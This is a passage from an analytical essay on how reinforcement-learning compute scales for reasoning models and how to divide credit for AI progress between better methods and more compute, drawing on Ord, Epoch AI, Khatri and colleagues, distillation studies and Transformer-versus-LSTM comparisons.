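| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by about 9%. The evidence from o1 and o3 suggests that this increase gives the same gain as tripling the number of tokens in every answer, so it was well worth it for a company with many users. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and the gain is no larger.

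Ord estimates that by late 2025 RL compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total by almost a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. To scale up its RL that much, the company would have to replace every GPU with five new data centres the size of the original and use five years of the world's electricity to run them. Even the 10,000-fold increase needed at a one-for-one rate would require 10,000 such data centres with 2025 chips. Ord's practical conclusion, that RL alone could not soon deliver another GPT-sized jump, therefore holds for either increase.

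Ord is less sure when the gains that take little compute will end. In October 2025 he expected room for one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, but in the November version he allows for "a further 10x or 100x".

Developers may have good reason to expand RL even after it stops being cheap. With Ord's slopes, a model trained with 1% more RL compute needs about 0.5% less inference compute to reach the same score. More RL therefore saves money as long as the RL bill is less than half of expected inference spending. A company that expects to spend $2 billion on inference could sensibly spend up to $1 billion on RL. Epoch AI reasons the same way about training in general, but the argument holds here only while both lines stay straight.

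The low base also affects whether a gain is attributed to a better method or to more compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o to "a major algorithmic innovation" because OpenAI didn't use much more training compute. That is right for total training compute, but o1's accuracy also rose steadily as OpenAI multiplied its RL compute by a hundred or more. The gain therefore looks like the result of a better method if all training FLOP are counted, but of a large increase in compute if only RL FLOP are counted.

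### What developers have disclosed about RL's share

Few developers publish how much compute they use for RL. DeepSeek is the main exception. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for all post-training, or about 0.2% as much. The figure rose to 3.75% for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built on the same pretrained model a month later.

Outside estimates of RL compute can be far off. Before R1-Zero's GPU-hours were widely known, Epoch AI put R1's RL at about 20% of the cost of pretraining, assuming the model had generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would have had to average about 377,000 tokens each to reach that total, almost six times the maximum length DeepSeek allowed. R1 went through more RL than R1-Zero alone, but probably not nearly enough to account for the difference.

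Other reasoning models of the time needed even less. Epoch AI estimates that RL took under 1% as much compute as pretraining for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both models had first been trained on reasoning written by stronger models, so these small shares are weak evidence of how much RL compute it takes to advance the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL, and that increasing spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. In June, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described RL spending as generally small next to pretraining. xAI's Grok 4 chart, published the following month, showed about equal compute for RL and pretraining. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but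 were probably close.

The newest SemiAnalysis estimates, which Lambert reproduces, imply that by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used about eight times as much compute for post-training and RL as for pretraining. These estimates cover everything the companies do with their chips, including experiments and trial runs. Epoch AI found that final training runs are a small part of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The ratio for any single released model could therefore be quite different from eight to one.

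Each rollout now also takes more compute, which accounts for much of the increase. Lambert cites data from Microsoft AI on a million rollouts from one day of training. The median rollout took 7 minutes and a single turn for mathematics and science, but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. Many tasks also need a second language model to grade the result, which adds compute. Eight times as much compute for RL as for pretraining can therefore produce far fewer results than it would have on the short mathematics problems of 2025.

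Smaller developers may divide their compute very differently. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open model, states that pretraining took most of the GPU-hours and that post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates that, for very small models, the best share of total compute for RL rises from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. Those models are far too small to determine the best share for a frontier model, but large companies' spending has moved in the same direction.

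### The premise that pretraining had stalled

Ord's broader conclusion also depends on the premise that scaling up pretraining no longer brings large gains. If so, and if RL is becoming too expensive, longer reasoning would be the only way left to turn more compute into better results. In his Forethought essay, Ord traces the premise to press reports from late 2024, in which unnamed employees of leading developers said that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. A shortage of good training text was one possible reason.

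That premise is now out of date. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had gained significantly from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI relied on GPT-4o for 18 months because of its own pretraining problems, which it had since fixed. The loss figures it released in November 2026 show its pretrained models improving faster than before.

The slopes on the o1 and o3 charts don't depend on the premise and should be judged on their own evidence. But they describe RL on a single pretrained model. A stronger pretrained model solves more of its hard tasks from the start, so it produces fewer groups of rollouts in which every attempt fails and learns more from the same RL compute. Developers who improve pretraining while expanding RL may therefore see better returns than the charts suggest, but some of those returns would come from pretraining.

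## What controlled experiments show about RL scaling

OpenAI's charts combine the effect of RL compute with the effects of everything else the company changed. Researchers can separate these effects by training the same open model many times and changing one thing at a time. In these experiments, performance usually levels off towards a ceiling as RL compute increases. Both the ceiling and how quickly performance approaches it depend on the training recipe and the pretrained model.

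### The S-curve and its three parameters

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest such study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They held back another 1,000 problems from the same collection, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times. The pass rate followed this law:

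R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ)

C is the RL compute so far, in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit, given the same model and training problems. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how sharply the curve rises around that midpoint.

For their standard recipe, Khatri and colleagues fitted A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. If the model starts at a pass rate of 30%, it can gain at most 31 points. After 5,084 GPU-hours, C_mid ÷ C is 0.5, and 0.5 raised to the power 1.92 is 0.26. The model has therefore made 1 ÷ 1.26, or 79%, of its possible gain and passes 54.5% of attempts. Doubling compute to reach the midpoint adds 9 points, and doubling it again adds another 9. The next two doublings add 4.5 and 1.5 points.

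With these values, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about ten times as much compute. The slope on a logarithmic chart depends heavily on which part of the curve the chart covers. In this example, the slope is 34 points per tenfold increase in compute at the midpoint and 12 points once 90% of the gain has been reached. Ord's figure of about 16 points for o1 therefore may not hold at higher or lower levels of compute. OpenAI's accuracy kept rising through four tenfold increases in compute, but OpenAI used a different test and probably improved its recipe between runs.

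### What moved the ceiling and what moved the speed

Khatri and colleagues started from a baseline recipe similar to DeepSeek's and changed one part at a time. Two changes raised the ceiling a lot. One was using 32-bit precision in the model's last layer during both generation and training, which raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. This helped because the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch.

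The other was the loss function, which determines how much each token in a rollout counts in the update. The baseline used DAPO's loss, which ignores some tokens once their probability has moved too far. The CISPO loss keeps those tokens but caps their weight. It reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO's loss and was far less sensitive to where the researchers set the limit.

They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and varied the scale of training in several ways.

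| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer rollouts (about 32,000 tokens, up from 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches (2,048 rollouts per step, up from 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout, 17 billion parameters per token) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Longer rollouts and larger batches both raised the performance ceiling but more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint of the curve. The larger model had the highest ceiling, and it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Changing the number of attempts per problem while keeping the total batch size fixed made little difference.

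Other choices mainly affected speed. These include how the algorithm averages the loss over rollouts, how it normalizes advantages, and whether training is asynchronous. Because the study measures compute in GPU-hours, a recipe that keeps the chips busier looks more efficient even if it uses just as many FLOP.

Ceiling and speed are harder to separate than the law implies. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished ScaleRL recipe, nearly every version reached the same ceiling to within 2 points, which is about how much the fitted ceiling varies between identical runs. Even going back to the DAPO loss or to lower precision made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, though higher precision still helped the larger model. The new loss and the higher precision had each fixed a weakness of the baseline, but the other parts of ScaleRL apparently fixed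 much of the same weakness.

The law also applies only to stable runs. The researchers' version of DeepSeek's recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. At the standard batch size, further training usually made the model worse once 10% to 15% of rollouts were cut off this way, and performance did not recover by itself.

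### How well the fits forecast longer runs

Khatri and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the first part of a run and forecasting the rest, and the forecasts matched the later results closely. In the longest run, which used the larger batches, they fitted the first 50,000 GPU-hours and trained to 100,000. In the runs that reversed one choice, they fitted the first 8,000 and trained to 16,000. For the larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 and trained to 45,000.

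However, these tests cover only a small part of each model's gain. The fitted parameters imply that the longest run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. In the other two cases, the model had made about 90% of its gain by the point where the fit ended. The forecasts therefore confirm that the curve flattens at the ceiling given by the law, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted that ceiling from the steep part of the curve.

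Predicting the ceiling is still useful, because other reasonable curves get it wrong. Pretraining results are usually fitted with a power law, in which the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks by a constant factor with each doubling of compute. Fitted to the longest run's data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, a power law gave a ceiling of 100%. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the ceiling fell to 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times.

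A second limit is that the 1,000 held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME, which the researchers did not train on, also rose with compute. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. A developer who watched only the held-out problems would have kept adding compute after it stopped improving scores on outside tests.

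Forecasts can hold over a much wider range of compute with a suitable task and measure. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing agents from scratch in two game environments. They used Elo, the chess rating system, to rate each agent by how often it outscored others on the same levels. Elo rose by about 240 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other, and forecasts held for up to 100 times more compute. Forecasts of the agents' average game score did not hold, because game scores don't rise smoothly as agents learn. In one game, the best model size also did not grow steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in every RL environment.

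### Straight lines over shorter runs

Most RL runs end long before the curve flattens. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, so a simpler law often fits just as well:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C ÷ C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two laws on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute.

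The two laws were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the line increasingly overestimated its scores. A developer could not have told from the first 200 steps which of these to expect. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests and average scores, but much less so for individual coding and planning tests.

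The fitted ceilings are even less certain than the forecasts. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fitting an S-curve to the same scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. A ceiling estimated from a run whose scores haven't begun to flatten is close to a guess. For the mathematics run on the same test, the fitted ceiling was 100% and the fitted midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours, although the run used only a few thousand.

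Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why both laws fit. They model RL as shifting probability among a fixed set of reasoning strategies, with the model's skill at each strategy also fixed. Under those assumptions, both laws approximate the true curve over a limited range, and the largest possible error grows roughly with the square of the range's width. Either the S-curve or the line can have the tighter error bound, depending on the case. A good fit over a short range is therefore weak evidence about whether a ceiling is nearby.

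On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose by about 13 points per tenfold increase in compute in the mathematics run and about 22 in the mixed run. Ord's estimate for o1 falls between the two. Coding problems made up less than a tenth of the mixed run's training set, yet adding them made the curve for mathematics much steeper. This supports Epoch AI's suggestion that better and more varied problems can produce steeper slopes than those of 2024. However, only the mixed run levelled off, so its steeper curve may partly mean that it reached its ceiling sooner.

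RL can also raise a model's score on one test while lowering its scores on others. The mathematics run raised the Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME from 14% to 33%, but its score fell from 66% to 60% on a test of following instructions and from 31% to 23% on a test of using software tools. A Gemma model trained on the same problems got better at using tools. Whether RL on mathematics helps or harms other skills seems to depend on the model as well as the training data.

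### How pretraining changes the returns to RL

All these experiments start from a finished pretrained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also varies pretraining. It uses chess, where models can be tiny and a program can check every move. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then learned from examples in which a model lists possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally did RL on chess puzzles. The model received a reward of 1 if every move in a puzzle was right and 0 otherwise. The RL experiments covered 36 pretrained models in four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

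Pretraining affected RL in two ways. A model with lower pretraining loss scored higher after a given amount of RL. The link also got tighter as RL went on: the rank correlation between loss and score rose from 0.93 in size at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. And models that had trained on more games improved faster during RL. The joint law combines the two effects:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL ÷ 10²⁰)

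L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute in FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. The study's fit for puzzles of medium to high difficulty is

f(L) = 0.03 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L)

By this formula, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the score from 24% to 43%. The second term, g(N, T), is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. It grows with the logarithm of T and about half as strongly with the logarithm of N.

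For the 20-million-parameter models, RL ran long enough to also estimate ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47%. The models were the same size and went through the same RL procedure, so the differences came from how long each had been pretrained, and pretraining loss explained about 90% of the variation. The ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' law therefore depends partly on the pretrained model. A developer whose RL run has plateaued can raise the ceiling by going back to pretraining.

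The study also found that on easy puzzles, the extra RL mostly raised the probability of moves the models were already likely to choose. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. The models considered more and better alternatives after the extra RL, but they did not look further ahead, and puzzles that needed more than five moves stayed hard.

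A smaller test with a language model gave similar results. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, saved 14 versions along the way and ran RL on them. Versions with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. The test used only one model size, so it doesn't show how to balance model size, pretraining data and RL.

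### Dividing a fixed budget

When total compute is fixed, using more of it for RL leaves less for pretraining. The chess study counts 10N FLOP for each rollout token. This includes the usual 8N for generating the token and training on it, plus 2N for running a frozen copy of the starting model, which is used to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it.

In the measured runs, small compute budgets were best used almost entirely for pretraining. Starting RL earlier left more compute for it, but the extra RL did not make up for a weaker starting model. As budgets grew, further pretraining helped less, and the optimal share of compute for RL increased. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

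To compare model sizes, the researchers combined the joint law with a formula that predicts pretraining loss from N and T. They then calculated the score for about 400 ways of splitting each of 260 budgets, at each of 13 model sizes. These calculations gave the best RL shares of 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million. The peak is rather flat, so missing the best split by a little barely lowers the score. The upward trend with model size is more reliable than the exact shares.

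The calculation stops at 10²¹ FLOP, while frontier models use at least ten thousand times as much. It can't be extended that far for several reasons. The first is that its RL term rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. A model with the lowest pretraining loss the fit allows, 0.412, would score about 68% after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. If each tenfold increase in RL compute added another 10 points, the predicted score would pass 100% soon after 10²³ FLOP, and any best split between pretraining and RL calculated from such scores would be meaningless.

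The rule that more pretraining makes RL faster also has a limit. In the study, the larger and better-trained models soon solved nearly all of the easiest puzzles, so their slopes on those puzzles were shallower. A frontier developer would face the same problem on any fixed set of tasks and would need a supply of harder ones to keep the slope steep.

The value of pretraining also differs between chess and language. Ten times more chess games cut the part of the loss that comes from limited data by a factor of nearly 5, compared with a standard estimate of about 2 for language. A split of compute that balances RL against pretraining for chess may therefore not suit language. The chess models also have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and need no knowledge of the world. For these reasons, the joint law doesn't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI are right to use about eight times as much compute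 for post-training as for pretraining.

### Who benefits from a better recipe

A better recipe is a software gain because it gets a higher score from the same compute. The size of the gain can still depend on how much compute a developer has, and this dependence differs for each parameter of the S-curve.

Halving C_mid halves the compute needed to reach any score between the start and the ceiling, for small and large laboratories alike, because the formula depends on compute only through C_mid ÷ C.

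Raising B makes the curve steeper around its midpoint, which lowers scores before the midpoint and raises them after it. In the experiments that each reversed one choice, CISPO had a B of 2.01 and the DAPO loss had a B of 1.77. If the two had the same midpoint and ceiling, CISPO would need 14% less compute to reach 90% of the total gain and 21% less to reach 97%.

Raising A matters most for the longest training runs. The next table compares the standard ScaleRL batches with the larger ones, using the fitted parameters and again assuming a starting pass rate of 30%.

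| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Standard batches | Larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 46% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 55% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

The curves for larger and standard batches cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours. Larger batches do worse before that point, but beyond it they reach scores that standard batches could not reach with any amount of compute. The exact crossing point depends on the assumed starting rate, and the larger batches' final lead only slightly exceeds the 2-point margin of error. But Khatri and colleagues saw the same reversal, with small batches doing better early and falling behind later. Some improvements to pretraining also help only at scale.

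The final 3 points depended on both the larger batches and enough compute to benefit from them. A laboratory limited to 20,000 GPU-hours per run would lose 5 points by adopting the larger batches.

The fix to numerical precision also raises the ceiling, but it adds little computation, and its benefit showed up in baseline runs of a few thousand GPU-hours. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could find and use such an improvement immediately.

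Finding improvements that help only late in training is harder, because they rank last in short tests. The S-curve lets researchers compare the fitted ceilings of two recipes without training either to the end, but the fits in this study became reliable only after a run had made most of its gain. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each run that reversed one choice. The whole project took four times as much compute as its longest run, even though ScaleRL combines methods that other researchers had already invented.

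## What it means for a gain in method to be a compute gain

Suppose a laboratory adopts the larger batches from Khatri and colleagues' experiments, also lengthens its runs past 38,000 GPU-hours, and gets a better model. Crediting the improvement only to a better method or only to more compute would leave out part of the explanation.

A gain is a disguised compute gain if people credit it to better methods, but it would have vanished or shrunk greatly had the developer kept compute fixed. Compute here means all the compute behind the result. There are four common ways to overlook its part in a gain:

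- An analyst leaves RL compute out of the accounts.
- The new model uses more inference compute because its answers are longer.
- The new method is a scale-dependent improvement, one whose benefit grows with compute.
- The model learns from the outputs of a larger model, and so borrows the compute that went into training it.

If papers reported all the compute they used, readers could see the missing RL compute, the compute used to generate longer answers, and the compute borrowed from other models. That still wouldn't settle how to divide the credit for an improvement that depends on scale, because the method and the extra compute produce the gain together.

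### Two tests that can disagree

We can test whether a gain is a compute gain by changing the recipe (the whole set of methods and data) while holding compute fixed, or by changing compute while holding the recipe fixed. These invented scores show how the two tests can conflict.

| | Little compute | Much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 20 | 30 |
| New recipe | 25 | 60 |

A developer gains 40 points by going from the old recipe with little compute to the new recipe with much more compute. If the developer changes the recipe first, the new recipe adds 5 points at the lower compute level, so it accounts for 12.5% of the gain and compute accounts for the rest. If the developer increases compute first, the extra compute adds 10 points with the old recipe, and the new recipe accounts for the other 30, or 75% of the gain.

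Both calculations are correct. The recipe alone adds 5 points, compute alone adds 10, and the other 25 come only from combining them. The recipe's share therefore depends on which change the analyst counts first. Averaging the two orders would give it 44%, but that is only a convention for dividing the 25 points. If the new recipe had scored 25 with less compute and 35 with more, it would have added 5 points at either level, and the order wouldn't matter.

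A developer deciding what to do next needs to know how much a recipe would add with the compute the developer already has. The new recipe adds 5 points for a laboratory with little compute and 30 for one with a lot, without either buying more chips.

### Using compute and being limited by it

A method uses compute if running it takes FLOP, and is limited by compute if more compute would noticeably improve the result. All training uses compute, but much of it is limited by something else. In Khatri and colleagues' fits, the standard ScaleRL recipe reached 61% after 50,000 GPU-hours and was still at 61% after 100,000. The second 50,000 GPU-hours made no noticeable difference because by then the recipe, the model or the training problems limited the result. OpenAI's o1 was still improving at the highest compute shown on its chart.

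A better method can make compute the limiting factor. In the table, much more compute adds only 10 points with the old recipe but 35 with the new one, so the laboratory now has a far stronger reason to want chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that research on model design has mainly worked this way. As training runs grow, updates become unstable, memory runs out and training becomes very slow. In their view, newer designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable at all, rather than because they saved FLOP.

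*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its benefits were hard to see. It became important once models were large enough to run short of memory.

Compute can also limit a single run when it doesn't limit the lab as a whole. That was the case while RL used such a small share of a lab's chips that the lab could easily give it more.

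### Compute-equivalent gain and where it fails

Before reasoning models existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare improvements that affected different tests. They converted each one into training compute, in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
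2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach this second performance without the improvement.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some above 20, although the extra training typically took less than 1% of the original compute.

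The compute-equivalent gain also depends on the amount of compute, as the invented scores show. If "much" compute is 100 times "little", and scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the old recipe gains 5 points per tenfold increase. With little compute, it would need ten times more to match the new recipe's score of 25, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10. With much compute, it would need six more tenfold increases to go from 30 to the new recipe's 60, so the gain is one million.

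Davidson and colleagues point out that an equally valid definition is how much less compute the new recipe needs to match the old one. The new recipe reaches a score of 30 with about 1.9 times the smaller amount of compute, which is 52 times less than the old recipe used. So at the same level of compute, the new recipe is worth a factor of either 52 or a million, depending on the definition. The larger number mostly reflects how little the old recipe gained from compute.

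Some of the published estimates have this problem. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences, Davidson and colleagues calculate a gain of more than 3,900 when performance is measured by how often people preferred its answers, but no gain on many standard language tests. They consider the first figure too optimistic because OpenAI trained the model for that kind of preference. For Minerva, a Google model that was fine-tuned on scientific text and took a majority vote over many answers, a straight-line fit gives a gain of 1,200,000 on one set of mathematics problems and 6 on an easier set.

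In other cases, no amount of extra compute would match the improvement. Davidson and colleagues decline to give a compute equivalent for many agent systems, because a bare language model can't run code or browse the web however long it is pretrained. The same problem arises when a method's performance levels off. Khatri and colleagues' baseline RL recipe levelled off at 52%, so more compute alone would not take it to 55%. Higher numerical precision raised the ceiling to 61%.

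Even an infinite gain doesn't show whether compute was responsible. Higher precision and larger batches both produce an infinite gain, but only higher precision helps a laboratory with few chips.

### Compute missing from the accounts

Suppose an analyst counts only pretraining FLOP, and pretraining compute stays the same while RL compute grows from 1% of it to 100%. Total training compute nearly doubles, so the analyst wrongly attributes a factor of about 2 to software. If RL compute grows to eight times pretraining compute, the error is a factor of about 9. These errors are modest compared with the gains people attribute to reasoning models. However, the totals count a FLOP of RL as equivalent to a FLOP of pretraining, and they obscure the growth in RL compute itself, which is 100-fold in the first case and 800-fold in the second.

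Much more compute can go unnoticed when answers are longer. The next table lists four of Davidson and colleagues' estimates, with the costs they calculated.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | unchanged |
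| Prompting a model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | up to 10 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and submitting the one a second model rates highest | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |

Choosing among 100 solutions appears to give the largest gain in the table relative to its training compute. That gain would vanish if inference compute were fixed at the amount needed for one answer, because there would be nothing to choose from. Teaching a model to use tools would still give a clear gain under the same limit.

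Epoch AI applied this measure to o1 and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times more pretraining compute to match it on three tests of science and mathematics. That calculation compares models by training compute, so its estimate of the method's gain includes whatever o1 gained by writing more.

### Compute borrowed from a larger model

The small model in the last row of the table is Orca, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on millions of answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT in many domains. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training Orca took about 8 × 10²² FLOP in all, which doesn't include the compute used to train GPT-4. They put that at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 240 times more.

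This kind of training is usually called distillation. In its original form, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token, not just which token came next. The term is also used more loosely for training on text that the teacher generated. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3% of the compute, a figure that again excludes the teacher's compute.

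A student model's share of the compute used to train its teacher depends on how many students the teacher has. Suppose that training the teacher takes 100 units of compute and training each student takes 1. If the developer trains one student, the total is 101 units. If it trains 100 students, the total is 200 units, or 2 per student. Both totals exclude the compute used to run the teacher.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when distillation is worthwhile. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. If a teacher already exists, or will be used for many students, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a level of compute that rises with the size of the student. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is the better choice. With enough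 data or compute, distillation never reaches a lower loss than ordinary training. A better teacher can produce a worse student, because a weak student may be unable to imitate it.

The student can occasionally beat its teacher in these experiments, but distillation mainly spreads capability that already exists. Davidson and colleagues note that it can't improve the largest models, which have no larger model to learn from. An analyst who sees small models catching up with older large ones will therefore measure rapid software progress, even if nobody has learned to build a better frontier model with the same compute.

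This applies to RL as well. Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning needed very little RL of their own, but both had first learned from reasoning written by stronger models, so they benefited from some of the compute used to build those models. A laboratory that already owns a stronger model to use as a teacher has already used that compute, and can keep training students with little additional compute on the chips it has.

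Some synthetic data involves no borrowing. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, then trained on the solutions that ran correctly. Training took 0.04% of the original compute, and the smallest model gained more from it than from becoming 22 times larger. Running the code showed which solutions were right. In a related comparison, a small model learned from a larger one's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% with unchecked solutions and to 38.2% with solutions checked by a program, so checking accounted for more than half of the total gain.

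### Improvements that grow with scale

Most estimates of software progress assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. For instance, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gave the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a single compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an uncertainty range of 3.3 to 45.7.

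In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether one number is enough. They compared Transformers, which can look back at every earlier token directly, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. They trained both at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

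In the first version of the paper, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. In a revised version, the figures for similar levels of performance are 7.9 and 29. The reason is that the two designs follow power laws with different exponents:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, C is training compute, and α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The advantage would be constant if both had the same α, but with these values it slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

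Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. They estimate that the total gain over an LSTM at that scale is 3,360 times, made up of three factors:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The factor of 352 comes from replacing LSTMs with an early form of Transformer. The factor of 3.7 comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study, which corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training text. They had followed a rule, known as Kaplan scaling, that made large models too big for the amount of text they trained on. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total gain.

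The extrapolation extends about 100,000 times beyond the largest LSTM runs, which stopped near 10¹⁷ FLOP. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, moves the total from 3,360 to 485 or 35,860. The first version extrapolated further, to 10²³ FLOP, and gave a total of more than 20,000. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap between the architectures. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew within the measured range is much stronger than the evidence for any 2023 figure.

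The smaller improvements yielded less together than separate tests suggested. When the researchers removed four changes that separate the modern Transformer from an early one, one at a time, the individual gains multiplied to 3.55. When they removed all four together, the gain was only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to fitting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Testing parts one by one can therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

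Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) applies the fixed-compute test to the whole period from 2017 to 2025, using figures from the first version. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, but would have risen 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. So more than 99% of the multiplier depended on the growth in compute, or about half of the gain if it is measured in doublings.

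The baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same recipe, a Transformer with mixture-of-experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. The efficiency gain of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against a Transformer without mixture-of-experts. Nobody discovers anything after the first model, so the apparent progress comes from an old discovery whose benefit grows with compute.

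Even the constant factor of 2 may be wrong. Forethought cites two other studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with compute, one finding a 7x gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20x gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, scale-dependent improvements contributed more than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

### Better data as the main source of progress

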